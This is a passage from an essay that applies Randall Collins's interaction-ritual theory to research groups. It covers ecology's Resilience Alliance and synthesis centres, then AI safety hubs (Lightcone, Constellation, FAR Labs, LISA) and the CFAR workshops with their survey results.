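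This would confirm the 2012 warning more strongly if Parker had only watched. At pivotal moments the leaders asked him for guidance based on his research, and he acknowledges that his advice shaped their decisions and the group's future. Leaders who have heard from a sociologist that growth destroys groups like theirs may be readier to close one down. Parker also writes that the Alliance had become stuck in a resilient but undesirable state, the same terms its members would use for a murky lake. He evidently understood the group very well, and he may have come to see it much as its members did.

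The history fits poorly with a simple version of Collins's theory, in which regular gatherings keep a group together. The group split even though members were still holding island meetings at the end. Collins could reply that the later meetings were failed rituals, but he would need records showing that entrainment fell before the disagreement began. Otherwise, the disagreement may have caused the meetings to fail.

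Emotional energy also poorly explains why the Alliance lasted so long. Even if an island meeting gave people ten times the lift of a good seminar, a half-life of three days would reduce that to the lift of a fresh seminar after ten days. Making a meeting more intense therefore prolongs its effect surprisingly little. Between island meetings, members may have relied on their shared vocabulary, as Collins would expect, but friendship, joint projects or the benefits of belonging to a famous group could also have held them together, and none of these explanations requires a theory of ritual.

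The Alliance's ideas outlasted the organisation. The concept of resilience had already spread through sustainability science, where people who had never attended the island meetings could use it. Anyone who counted only surviving organisations would miss this influence and class the Alliance as a failure.

### Working groups at synthesis centres

Hackett and Parker also studied meetings that nobody expects to produce a lasting group. These take place at synthesis centres, institutes that bring together researchers from different fields to combine existing data, methods and theories. Ecologists were early to set up such centres. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual format, in which about five to fifteen scientists, policy makers and practitioners work on one problem for several days, away from other demands.

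According to Hackett and colleagues, participants in such a group start out somewhat resistant to working with people from other disciplines or professions. Emotional energy and solidarity get them past this, and trust grows. They can then alternate between proposing ideas and criticising them. A group needs to do both, because it needs ideas to work on and criticism to tell the good ones from the bad. In the review of synchrony experiments cited earlier, moving together made people more willing to accept a group's ideology uncritically. If Hackett and colleagues are right, closeness can also make criticism easier, provided that the group sets aside time for it.

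Researchers who observed these groups over long periods conclude that the groups do in days what takes others months or even years. Some of that speed may have nothing to do with emotion. A five-day meeting of eight-hour days gives people forty hours together. A group that meets for an hour a week would need forty weeks to match that, and its members would spend some of each hour remembering where they had left off. Synthesis groups also work with data that other people may have spent years collecting. To attribute the speed to emotional energy, researchers would need to compare working groups that had equal hours and equal data but differed in how well their members got on.

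Hackett is not neutral on the value of these centres. He co-wrote *Accelerate synthesis in ecology and environmental sciences* (Carpenter, Armbrust and colleagues, 2009), which calls for new national or international programmes of ecological synthesis. Parker co-wrote a 2017 article titled *Synthesis Centers as Critical Research Infrastructure*. This is no sign of bad faith, since people who have watched something work up close often become its advocates, but it would be good to also have observers who began by expecting to be unimpressed.

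Some of the sequence can now be measured. In 2018, Parker published an article with Hackett and others on using sociometers, wearable sensors that record how people interact, to study entrainment and creativity in small groups. The sensors would suit a working group of ten people who spend a week in one building. Researchers could check whether entrainment on Monday predicts how freely people criticise each other on Thursday, the order that Hackett and colleagues describe.

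### Activists who keep losing

Researchers at a synthesis centre usually finish the week with results, and the Alliance won much of its argument, but many groups have to carry on without that encouragement. In *Laughing Saints and Righteous Heroes*, Summers Effler asks why people keep fighting for causes despite consistent failure, and how their groups survive burnout and high turnover. She did three years of fieldwork with STOP, which campaigned against the death penalty, and a group of Catholic Workers, who try to relieve poverty. Both groups faced an unfriendly political climate, internal conflict and an uncertain income.

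An execution has a set date, and if it goes ahead, the campaigners against it have visibly lost. Catholic Workers can succeed in feeding the poor every evening, even though poverty is no closer to ending. Based on Collins's theory, one would expect the campaigners to gather intensely around each case and then lose energy, and the Catholic Workers to get smaller but steadier amounts of energy from daily tasks they do together.

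As her subtitle, *Emotional Rhythms in Social Movement Groups*, suggests, she treats a group's survival as depending on how its members' feelings rise and fall over time. In Collins's model, defeat does not have to break a group, since people who spend the night of an execution together may draw closer, as mourners do. The member who has to cheer everyone up after each defeat is more likely to burn out.

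Clarke says in *A Study in Activist Sustainability* that the book is full of stories and vivid detail that would suit narrative journalism. Unlike a survey, this kind of evidence lets a reader follow how one evening led to the next. But the reader has to trust that the author picked typical evenings, and two groups are too few to show which of their many differences mattered.

A further difficulty is that observers need a group that lasts long enough to study, and they usually pick one that has done something notable. Suppose that forty research groups meet on islands and forty meet in ordinary seminar rooms, and four of each flourish, so the islands made no difference. A sociologist who studies one of the four successful island groups will still find years of intense meetings followed by success, and its members will sincerely credit the meetings. The thirty-six island groups that failed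 also had intense meetings, but no one studied them. Nor can anyone observe what the Resilience Alliance would have achieved if Holling had held its meetings in a university conference room. The field experiments and the cancelled conference in the previous section have comparison groups, so they can address what would have happened otherwise, but they reveal much less about what happened in the room.

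### What alignment camps share with these groups

Parker and Hackett treat the Alliance as the core of a scientific/intellectual movement, a concept from the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross. AI safety researchers had taken an interest in the concept by the time of *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview with Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley. By the definition Muehlhauser summarises, such a movement has a fairly coherent programme for changing a field, which its core members consciously pursue. The programme goes against what others in the field expect. That makes the movement political, because its success would change who holds which position.

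Most alignment camps fit this description reasonably well. Like the Alliance, they have had to persuade sceptics in a larger and older field, in their case machine learning. They hold invitation-only retreats, and some began as groups of friends who later had to hire strangers and write budgets. Hackett and colleagues add that movements do better when they have money, emotional commitment, prominent supporters and places to recruit. Cohort fellowships are one such place, and they bring in newcomers so quickly that the camps probably share the Alliance's trouble with growth.

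Like the activists, people at alignment camps are trying to prevent a catastrophe and never get to see that they have succeeded. Those who think the danger is growing may also feel that they lose ground every year. This gives them a reason to gather and strong feelings to share, though it could just as easily exhaust them.

Members of the Alliance worked in different places, met on an island for short periods, and then went back to colleagues who had not been there. Their history is therefore evidence about occasional seclusion, and only weak evidence about hubs, where people share an office every working day. The island also held one group, whereas a hub houses several camps and people who belong to none. Synthesis groups resemble a camp even less, since they deliberately bring together people from different fields, who part after a few days.

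Alignment camps also face more outside pressure. A new model can make a research question obsolete within months, while the lakes and forests that ecologists study mostly change more slowly. Researchers who leave a camp may get much better salaries at AI companies, a temptation that Catholic Workers don't face. A camp could therefore lose members for reasons that would not have affected an island group or a soup kitchen. No sociologist appears to have followed an alignment camp for close to fifteen years, so most of what outsiders know about the camps' meetings comes from the people who organised, funded or attended them.

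## Records of the shared offices in Berkeley and London

Four shared offices have housed much of the field's face-to-face work: the Lightcone Offices, Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI. Much of the public information about them comes from announcements, job advertisements and fundraising pages, which were written to attract tenants, staff or money. The organisers of the Lightcone Offices wrote the frankest account, because they were closing the offices and no longer needed to advertise them.

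### The Lightcone Offices, 2021 to 2023

The Lightcone Offices grew out of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI, many of whose readers call themselves rationalists. Oliver Habryka formed a team in 2017 to revive the site. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021), he wrote that the team had also held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people, written software that helped a charitable fund give away over $30 million, and opened an office in the Bay Area. He invited anyone who wanted to build a campus for 1,000 people to get in touch. In the comments, a colleague pictured a hub of about 500 people in the Bay Area within five to ten years, with smaller ones in other cities.

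The office opened in August 2021 in rooms rented from WeWork and was running within three weeks. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), 500 to 600 people used it, including guests and people who came only for parties. About 100 had more or less permanent access. AI Impacts, Encultured, and FAR, a non-profit that does technical AI safety research, had their main offices there. Many trainees from SERI MATS, a cohort fellowship, came for two and a half months.

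Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000 and contractors about $5,000. With staff time, which the organisers put at $75,000 a year, the total was about $116,000 a month, or $1,160 for each of 100 regulars. The true figure may be higher, since *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a discussion of Lightcone's 2022 finances, mentions $3 million for operating the offices that year. Habryka wrote there that most of Lightcone's money had come from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2022 a good deal also came from the Future Fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in fraud that November. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* reproduces the description of a two-year, $4.5 million grant for Lightcone's general support, including the offices.

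Ben Pace, who made many of the admission decisions, described three considerations. He admitted people whose work on preventing human extinction the team respected. He also admitted people and organisations in good standing among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists, who give priority to the far future. Good standing could mean having widely read research or major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. He excluded people whom many members would find repellent or frightening, and people who had lied, committed sexual assault or broken other important norms. He wrote that good standing had dominated many of his choices in the office's last year.

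### Why the organisers closed an office that people liked

In January 2023 Pace told members that the office would shut on 24 March. The organisers were not closing it for lack of demand. Pace had interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other members for about 45 minutes each, and had learned of benefits he hadn't known about. In the comments under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a MATS trainee estimated learning more than three times as fast there because they could talk to so many alignment researchers.

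Their main reason was doubt about the people the office served. Habryka had opened it on the assumption that effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers were roughly on the right track, so helping them grow would help the world. By October 2022, before FTX collapsed, he was listing his doubts. He thought that people worried about AI had done a great deal to speed it up, and that many self-described alignment researchers mainly wanted the field to look legitimate. The FTX fraud reduced his trust further, because he saw it as an extreme case of a habit of dishonesty he had already noticed. By January he thought it quite possible that the office was doing harm by speeding up everything around it more or less indiscriminately.

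Pace's reasons had more to do with the office itself. Lightcone was also renovating a former hotel, and he felt he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a place, ideally half, to know how its culture was changing. He also found it hard to experiment with an office, because organisers commit to providing desks and then leaving people alone. He would rather have run a stream of workshops and retreats with a small office attached. He would have preferred to start the trainees with a four-day workshop, so the team could get to know them and choose a few to invest in.

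Pace felt that the members had little common spirit and did not do much for one another. He thought that people who give themselves fully to something usually make art about it, such as songs, stories and in-jokes, and soon after the opening he concluded that nobody would. He also saw few new projects, except between people who already had a long history together. In Collins's theory, songs and in-jokes are group symbols, so their absence suggests that the members never had a successful ritual as a whole office in the year and a half they shared it.

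Pace named some exceptions. Alex Mennen gave talks on mathematics, the alignment researcher John Wentworth ran sessions called Framing Practica, and teams worked together on shard theory, an account of how training gives a system its values. In each case people gathered around one subject because a member had started an activity, as expected if a common focus matters more than the building. But people who start seminars may already be keen, and they might have been just as generous to their colleagues in an office without seminars.

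These are one organiser's impressions, written while he was giving up the project. Habryka admitted that some of his gloom might come from watching his social circle become more professional and lose things he liked, and that people in that position often invent fancy reasons for preferring the old ways. Pace complained that many newcomers to effective altruism wanted an interesting, well-paid job among nice nerds more than they wanted to do what was right. If he was right, a selection effect could explain the missing songs, because the members were lukewarm when they arrived. The lack of new projects is also weak evidence, because at the rates from the Harvard experiment, even regular poster sessions would give a hub of 100 people only about six extra pairs of collaborators.

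The closure is probably a poor test of what happens to alignment camps when they lose their meeting place, because much of the group seems to have moved without dispersing. One commenter understood that the resident organisations had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders. FAR opened its own shared office in Berkeley that same month. Lightcone's team went on to run Lighthaven, a venue in the former hotel that mostly hosts programmes and has 10 to 20 permanent residents.

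### Constellation

Constellation existed by October 2022, when Habryka wrote that the arrival of Constellation and his own office had made worries about status in the Bay Area a lot worse. It began under Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In 2023 critics on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether Redwood had produced enough for the $20 million or so it had received. Nate Thomas, who co-founded Redwood, replied that around a third of the money was for running Constellation. That would be nearly $7 million. Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* records that he led Redwood for two years and then became chief executive of Constellation. So for a time, one of the research groups in the building ran the office that the others used.

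Constellation is now an independent non-profit and much larger than the Lightcone Offices were. Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, a job advertisement, describes five floors of an office building in downtown Berkeley. The Impact Job's *Constellation Institute* reports that over 200 people use the workspace each week, and Built In's *Constellation Institute* lists 49 employees. Lightcone's campus team had four people in January 2023. Many of Constellation's staff run programmes, but the difference in staff size still matters if hosting is tiring. Collins expects people who must keep supplying a group's enthusiasm to become exhausted, and Habryka and Pace both mention stress. A paid staff of dozens can share the work, although a gathering that employees organise as part of their job may more easily become an empty ritual.

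Constellation's leadership has changed again. The Org's page *Nate Thomas* lists him as a former chief executive who remains founder and adviser, and Constellation names Nicole Ross, who previously led its work on events and cooperation, as interim chief executive. Constellation already supported fellowships, including ones for Anthropic and OpenAI, and was due to start a three-month residency for generalists in summer 2026. It also hosts visitors for short stays and offers ongoing access to "select individuals and teams" in AI safety.

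Visiting fellows stay for three to six months. According to *Visiting Fellow*, an advertisement with an October 2025 deadline, they can use the workspace at any hour, attend regular talks by senior researchers, come to social events and get comments on their research. Guest speakers present at a weekly seminar. An executive chef leads the kitchen, and according to the staff page, his meals have made the space a gathering place for everyone.

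Constellation's description on The Impact Job says that, unlike a conference, it operates all the time, which lets relationships and trust develop. This agrees with Collins's prediction that frequent contact sustains people better than rare events, but the claim comes from an organisation that provides the frequent contact. Constellation's *Network & Research* adds that some papers exist only because their authors met there. That may well be true, though some of the same people would have found each other anyway. At the Harvard base rate of 0.06 per cent a year, about 12 of the 19,900 pairs in a group of 200 would write a paper together without any organised sessions.

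### FAR Labs and the London Initiative for Safe AI

FAR Labs opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, written about six months later, reports some 30 members, most of them from four anchor organisations. FAR Labs was then inviting applications from one to three more organisations and a few independent researchers, aiming to reach 40 to 50 people. It later had about 40. Members had to be working on AI safety or something close to it, such as advocacy or fundraising. Their dues covered all or nearly all of the daily running costs, and grants were to pay for workshops and visitors.

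The announcement promises private offices, desks, meals and a gym, and puts great work first among its aims. It also promises a warm culture with interesting and fun conversations. But the staff had concentrated on the building, food and equipment for the first six months, and programmes for members were to begin in 2024. FAR Labs therefore began with what Lightcone had supplied in plenty and postponed what Pace thought Lightcone had lacked.

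The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Its founders, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, argued that London had many able researchers who would not move to California because of visas, partners or family, and that no other office in the city housed only AI safety professionals. The first tenants included Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact, and several training programmes held their cohorts there. LISA also gave researchers with employers elsewhere, including people affiliated with Edinburgh, Mila in Montreal and Anthropic, daily company that their own institutions could not.

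Residents could use their desks at any time and got lunch, dinner, regular socials and talks by well-known researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Long-term residents' fees depended on their circumstances, and a few short-term visitors paid nothing. LISA's staff and an advisory board judged applicants on research quality, agreement with its mission, and "cultural fit". Residents mostly needed a record of good safety research or a convincing reference, as well as evidence of humility and curiosity.

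The founders were already planning a move to a larger office, and they set goals for LISA for the next two years, to about the end of 2025. They hoped that former residents would by then hold important jobs in industry, universities and government, and they already counted it as a success that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute had hired people from LISA. A hub that counts such departures as successes can't also be judged by how many people stay. These careers also link the hubs. Henry Sleight, who sat on LISA's first advisory board, now works on special projects at Constellation.

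Organisers have continued to propose new hubs. In January 2025 Manifold asked Open Philanthropy to support one in San Francisco, in *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025). Manifold praised Constellation, FAR Labs and Lighthaven for cultivating a community but argued that the leading AI companies and the start-ups were across the bay.

### Which of Collins's ingredients the records show

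The table marks an ingredient as documented if somebody counted it, described it happening or published a rule about it, and as inferred if the records only make it likely.

| Office | Bodily presence | Barrier to outsiders | Shared focus | Shared mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | Documented by weekly counts of keycards in 2022 | Documented by the admission rules, though members often brought guests | Documented for a few members' sessions, apparently weak otherwise | Absent across the office, according to Pace |
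| Constellation | Documented at over 200 people a week | Documented, since it selects who has access | Inferred from weekly seminars and shared meals | Inferred from members' praise |
| FAR Labs | Inferred from about 30 members, later 40 | Documented by applications, dues and a rule about members' work | Absent from the 2023 announcement | A stated aim |
| LISA | Inferred from its list of tenants | Documented by a selection process and fees | Inferred from talks and workshops | A stated aim |

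The barrier to outsiders is well documented at every office because each one has to tell applicants how to get in. No one seems to have recorded focus and mood, which matter most in Collins's theory. A calendar shows that a talk took place, but the lively seminar and the flat one described earlier would have identical entries.

Constellation could find out more with little effort. A Constellation job listed on Built In includes studying members' experience through interviews and statistics. If the person in that job recorded who came to each seminar and asked a few of them the next morning what they had started doing since, Constellation would have some of the data Collins wanted on emotional energy.

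### Lunches, talks and admission rules

All four offices feed their members, and food took about 30 per cent of the Lightcone Offices' monthly budget. Lunch at a table of five or six can easily become a natural ritual, because people face each other, follow one conversation and notice when somebody drifts off. On Constellation's website, Jaime Sevilla, who runs the research group Epoch AI, praises its lunches for always starting rich discussions about the future of AI. But a dining room of a hundred people holds perhaps fifteen separate conversations, like the staid New Year party that never came together at midnight. Lunch probably bonds the people at each table, but the office as a whole only if they keep changing tables.

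Lunch may also bind people to something other than their camp. Someone who had worked at the Lightcone Offices almost from the start recalled that conversations there turned far too often to strategy, forecasting and how to build the field. They thought this happened because an accessible topic can take over a room with fewer interested people. If so, shared meals drew attention to the subjects all the camps had in common and away from each camp's technical problems. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, says on Constellation's website that he had always wanted to belong to a team of very clever people giving their all to something meaningful, and that only Constellation had felt like one. He is describing loyalty to a hub, which a visitor could feel even while losing interest in the approach that brought him there.

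A weekly talk gives an office its best chance of having one focus. At Constellation the speakers are guests, who cover technical research, governance and security. In Collins's model the person at the centre gains the most energy, so much of it leaves with the guest. The subject also changes every week, which gives the audience little chance to build up a vocabulary. At Lightcone, members led the sessions that Pace admired, and the sessions returned to the same kind of work. If talks help mainly by spreading information, however, guests should be better, because they know things the residents don't. An office could alternate guest talks and member-led sessions for a year and see which led people to start work together or to come back the next week.

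Lightcone's admission rule seems to have worked against the solidarity its organisers wanted. When a commenter pointed out that Lightcone could have filtered people as it liked, one of the organisers replied that the office existed to serve effective altruism as a whole, and that Lightcone could not decide on its own who belonged to the movement. The organisers had made a point of welcoming, for example, the first effective altruist from some country, even when they weren't excited about that person's work, because the movement would benefit from more connections. That is a sensible way to create weak ties between distant circles. Collins would not expect it to produce a close group, because members can infer from such a barrier that everyone in the room has a good reputation, but they learn little about what they share.

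Pace describes a newcomer to the office who explained that the project they had joined was looking for "The next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". Yudkowsky and Christiano are two of the best-known alignment thinkers, and they disagree about how hard alignment is. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted to find, the newcomer said they didn't know much about him, but a colleague used the phrase a lot. The two names worked as symbols of the group, and people could repeat them without having taken part in the arguments that had made them important.

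The same long-standing member advised organisers of future offices to choose people with a common interest, and said that at least 60 to 70 per cent should want to understand agents (systems that pursue goals), not only to prevent a catastrophe. A reply strongly disagreed, arguing that an office should not tie itself to one way of doing safety research. Others thought that one office could concentrate on a single research agenda if there were other offices nearby. The disagreement was about whether a hub should favour cohesion or openness to new ideas, and Collins's model suggests that there is a real trade-off between them. None of the four offices seems to have tried the narrower rule, so nobody knows how much it would increase cohesion.

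### Insularity

Habryka's strongest complaint about the culture was that alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in it. Many had told him that they thought better after leaving Berkeley or keeping their distance from the core of the community. He said he did not know whether the evidence supported this. People who leave a place also usually have a reason to speak badly of it. He also reported that several of the plans he thought most likely to prevent extinction, such as slowing AI down, had become hard to discuss. A barrier that keeps out people with other views would contribute to this.

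Critics could use some of Constellation's own publicity. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says that conversations there were essential to forming his views on how AI might cause harm and which safety research should come first. *Constellation Institute, Inc*, a fundraising page, reports that many researchers have changed direction after working with others there, and credits that work for the change. Constellation presents this as learning, and it may be. But someone who agrees with experts after spending three months with them has either heard good arguments or adjusted to the company, and a testimonial cannot show which. Better signs of learning would be visitors leaving in disagreement with their hosts about as often as the evidence warrants, or changing their minds in different directions.

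The hubs have answers to this criticism. Fox and colleagues said that LISA would support a wide range of agendas, because nobody yet knows which will work, and would guard against groupthink. They expected some of the ideas to fail and saw that as a sign of enough variety. FAR Labs wanted to welcome many viewpoints. Constellation employs people to strengthen ties between parts of the field, and one of its programme managers founded The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about the future of AI. Constellation also brings in senior decision-makers for briefings and held a day for industry professionals in November 2025.

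LISA's selection process makes its answer less convincing. Its advisory board consisted of the heads of member organisations, so the first tenants helped to choose later ones. References came partly from MATS mentors, and LISA had advertised only by word of mouth. A careful board could still pick people unlike itself, but mostly from among friends of friends. The briefings and open days are also limited, because visitors hear from the residents for a day, which is likely to change the visitors more than the residents.

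The research on proximity gives the hubs some support because the start-ups and the Harvard scientists gained more from people who differed somewhat from them than from people who did the same work. A building that holds several alignment camps may therefore make each camp less insular while the building as a whole is cut off from the rest of machine learning. Despite this isolation, members would honestly report hearing many different views every day.

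### Deference to senior people and funders

When a reader asked why people think less clearly in Berkeley, a reply under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* blamed the Bay Area's strong but ambiguous, high-stakes status hierarchy. The writer felt a huge need to adopt certain views, show "good judgement" and conform on moral questions in order to get anything done. This pressure had become harsher after FTX collapsed, because there was less money to go round. The account fits Collins's theory, in which people who must keep deferring to those above them lose energy and initiative. But the reply blames competition for funding as much as face-to-face interaction, and that competition would exist even if everyone worked from home.

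Lightcone's admission rule connected grants to office access. A large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX counted towards the good standing that got people in, and once in they met others who might recommend them for further grants. Funders did not have to ask for any of this. Lightcone was funded by the same sources, and it had also written grant-making software for another of its funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A junior researcher who disagreed with others in the office might reasonably have wondered whether funders would hear about it.

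Habryka's own feelings are hard to fit into Collins's model, since as the office's founder he might have been expected to gain energy from his central place in it. He wrote that he was worried and stressed about being left out of some important inner circle, and feared that the office had hardened a hierarchy he did not believe in. Perhaps people measured their rank against the whole Bay Area network rather than the office, so that a host could be central at lunch and still feel marginal. The theory allows for this, since a person's energy depends on the whole chain of encounters, but this also makes it harder to isolate one hub's effect on its members.

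The organisers' main remedy for sycophancy is to charge for desks. Lightcone's team said in early 2025 that the incentives at Lighthaven were much less weird and sycophantic because most users paid. The former member who criticised the conversation at the offices had similarly argued that when a good thing is free, somebody has to keep refusing people, and places go to those with status. FAR Labs and LISA both charged their long-term members. Fees probably reduce flattery of the host, though they matter less where members pay them with grants from the hub's own funders.

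Deference can also help newcomers. Someone who has worked on alignment for two months is usually wrong to trust their own judgement over that of someone with ten years' experience, and Collins thinks people who defer for a while learn the most. Deferring does harm on questions where the senior people are guessing, as Pace thought they often were. He believed that fewer than a dozen people had done really great work in alignment, and that the field was too quick to present anyone who showed intelligent thought as a great researcher to learn from.

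A hub could tell useful deference from conformity by asking newcomers specific questions on arrival, such as whether a particular method will catch a deceptive model, and asking again six months later. If their answers moved towards those of senior people, and experiments later showed the senior people were right, deferring helped. If their answers also moved towards those of senior people on questions nobody could yet check, the influence of rank would be a likelier explanation.

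### People left outside

Habryka especially regretted keeping interesting but slightly awkward people out of the Lightcone Offices. He had felt strong social pressure to do so, gave in to it, and later thought this had probably been a terrible mistake. Refusing someone who has lied or committed assault is different, because members need to feel safe. Several of the researchers whom alignment camps now admire were presumably awkward company at some point. A rule against people whom others would not like to work with covers both cases, which makes it easy to treat shyness as an offence.

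Keeping a group small and attentive means excluding some people. Ai Salon, which held an evening at FAR Labs on funding for AI safety, warned that space was very limited and that it could not always accept everyone. Organisers will go on turning people away, because small discussions work better than large ones according to almost every theory. When too many suitable people apply, organisers could choose among them by lottery, which would avoid some arguments about status and create the random assignment that researchers need.

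Distance probably keeps more people out of the shared offices than admissions does. When Lightcone advertised jobs in Berkeley in 2021, one commenter described a friend who wanted to leave finance for AI safety but would have had to give up a city, a community and a house, and whose partner had a job. The commenter thought that New York, London and other cities were full of qualified people with nowhere to apply. A Lightcone team member agreed that there were incredible people elsewhere but said that a new hub needs existing organisations to fill it, and organisations tend to start where there is already a hub. LISA avoided this problem by opening in London, where the big AI companies and the British government were already hiring. People in smaller cities without an AI company or a government institute nearby still have to move or go without a hub.

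## Retreats, conferences and designed ceremonies in AI safety

Researchers who cannot move to Berkeley or London can still visit for a few days. Organisers can arrange a strong ritual more easily at a short gathering than in an office, because they choose the guests, fill the timetable and decide when it ends. But after the guests go home, Collins expects most of the emotional energy they gained to fade within a couple of weeks.

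### Four days in a shared house

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, teaches techniques for reasoning clearly and acting on the conclusions. Its co-founder and director, Anna Salamon, wrote in CFAR's 2025 announcement of new workshops that it ran about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020. In CFAR's fundraising post later that year, she put the number of guests at about 1,900. Most of CFAR's donations in those years came from people worried about AI, many of whom gave because it found recruits for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

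About 25 guests arrive at the workshop on a Wednesday evening and leave on Sunday night or Monday morning. Most share bedrooms in a large house, do exercises in pairs and talk over meals and into the evening. Kingsley notes in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (2025) that full workshops tend to be isolated from other groups. Salamon likes the length because guests spend two days getting used to strangers, which leaves two and a half for earnest conversation. She also thinks people will try out a way of thinking when those around them are doing the same and seem happy with it. Nearly all of this is consistent with Collins's theory of interaction rituals.

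The workshops also produced group symbols. At one workshop in the 2010s, the guests ended every session by chanting "3-2-1 Victory!" Salamon credits CFAR with spreading several terms through the rationalist and effective altruist communities. One is "double crux", a method in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds. Another is "TAPs" (trigger-action plans), which are decisions to do a particular thing whenever a particular cue occurs. At a party in Berkeley, a newcomer can tell from these words who has been to a workshop.

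Salamon now criticises how she ran the early workshops. She was frightened about AI all the time, and she paid most attention to guests who might do good work on AI safety, donate, or organise other alumni. She thinks this narrowed the alumni community, and that the instructors claimed more authority than they had earned. If Collins is right about attention, the guests she favoured probably went home with the most emotional energy. The instructors were also at the centre of attention, but they did not thrive. Many CFAR staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and Salamon compares the instructors' troubles to those of travelling bands. CFAR now employs its instructors very part-time.

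The new workshops spread attention more evenly. In November 2025 guests spent three and a half hours on an exercise called Questing, in which one person works on whatever they like for about ten minutes while a partner helps as directed, and then they swap. Guests rated it the best activity of the workshop. Similar exercises in earlier years had left many people feeling hurried or attacked, so taking turns cannot fully explain the high rating.

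Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR until 2019, advised people not to go. He wrote under the announcement that guests are vulnerable when they spend days away from home questioning their goals among instructors of higher status. He believed that some staff had put their own agendas ahead of guests' interests, though he thought over 95 per cent of guests had no such problem. He gave few details, and others asked for more. CFAR itself tells people with a history of mania or psychosis that they should probably stay away.

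CFAR and MIRI also ran workshops together for programmers and other technical people, about nine a year from early 2018. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, these lasted four days and took place in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, a two-hour drive from Berkeley. The days combined talks on AI risk with material on reasoning, and the evenings often involved games or a night hike. MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. The last workshops took place in early 2020, before the pandemic.

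MIRI also used these workshops to decide whom to hire. In *AIRCS Workshop*, a participant called Arthur reports that a recruiter turned him down half a week after the event. Someone involved in the decision confirmed in a reply that they had used the workshop to decide whether to make him an offer at that point. During a trip to the beach, Arthur had told the recruiter that he found the event complicated to navigate. A night hike with a possible employer could easily become a forced ritual, like the job visits that Collins describes.

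### What remained a year later

CFAR's published follow-ups are unusually detailed, so they are the best place to look for the drop-off within a year that Collins noted among religious converts. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) compared participants' survey answers from about a week before a workshop with their answers an average of 361 days later. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 (69 per cent) filled in the second. The table gives some of the changes in standard deviations, much like the effect sizes in the synchrony experiments.

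| What guests reported | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Feeling motivated while working | 0.24 | Yes |
| Confidence in solving problems | 0.16 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with friendships | 0.11 | No |
| Social support | 0.11 | No |
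| Useful conversations about biases and plans | 0.02 | No |

The first five rows resemble emotional energy, and the last three concern ties to other people. A bonding ritual should improve both, so it is surprising that friendships showed no clear change, especially as Salamon says many guests told her they had made their first friends since college. The new friends may have lived far away, but they should still have raised Keys's measure of social support, which included the number of people who would let the guest stay the night if necessary. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the gain in confidence barely reached statistical significance.

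By Collins's estimate, the lift from the workshop itself could not have lasted until even the earliest follow-up, which came 190 days after the first survey, or more than 60 half-lives if the half-life is three days. Keys also found almost no correlation (-0.05) between people's gains and the time before their follow-up. With so few people, the true correlation could be as low as about -0.2, so gains could still have declined slowly between six and eighteen months. The survey did not measure the first few weeks, when emotional energy should fade fastest.

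If the gains were real, something else must have lasted, perhaps a technique or further contact. Kuhn (2014) reported that, a bit over a year after a workshop, he hardly ever forgot appointments or lost track of correspondence, because he had built a system of tools and daily and weekly reviews. *The January 2013 CFAR workshop*, another guest's retrospective, describes a large and persistent benefit, with the caveat that its author lives near Berkeley and had many chances to stay connected to CFAR. Collins's theory can explain gains sustained by further contact, but it explains little about gains from a technique.

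The gains may also be partly illusory. The study had no control group, although a small randomised trial that CFAR ran in 2012 also found gains in confidence and emotional stability. Keys warns that guests learn which answers CFAR considers good, so he would put less weight on their claims to plan for obstacles, which contribute to the largest figure in the table. Missing replies are probably a smaller problem. For the two latest workshops, he followed up until 42 of 48 guests had answered, and the average gain was the same as in the whole sample.

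Survey response and happiness do not show whether guests kept working on AI safety. CFAR (2017) came closer by asking all 894 of its alumni whether it had increased their positive impact on the world. About half replied. From the answers and a few follow-up conversations, staff judged that CFAR had played a significant part in moving 159 people onto high-impact paths that were substantially better than their old ones. Of these, 28 had taken concrete steps towards a career in technical AI safety but did not yet have a job or a record in it, 15 had worked or collaborated with MIRI, and 32 counted mainly because of their donations.

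Continued involvement with CFAR was associated with greater impact. Of the 159, 35 per cent had volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7 per cent of the other respondents, and 29 per cent had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, also compared with 7 per cent. An interaction ritual chain should produce this pattern, but so would a selection effect. CFAR points out that the most enthusiastic people might attend more events, move and have more impact anyway. The measure of impact also makes the pattern harder to interpret, because working at CFAR or leading a local group could count as impact, and people who do either naturally go to more CFAR events.

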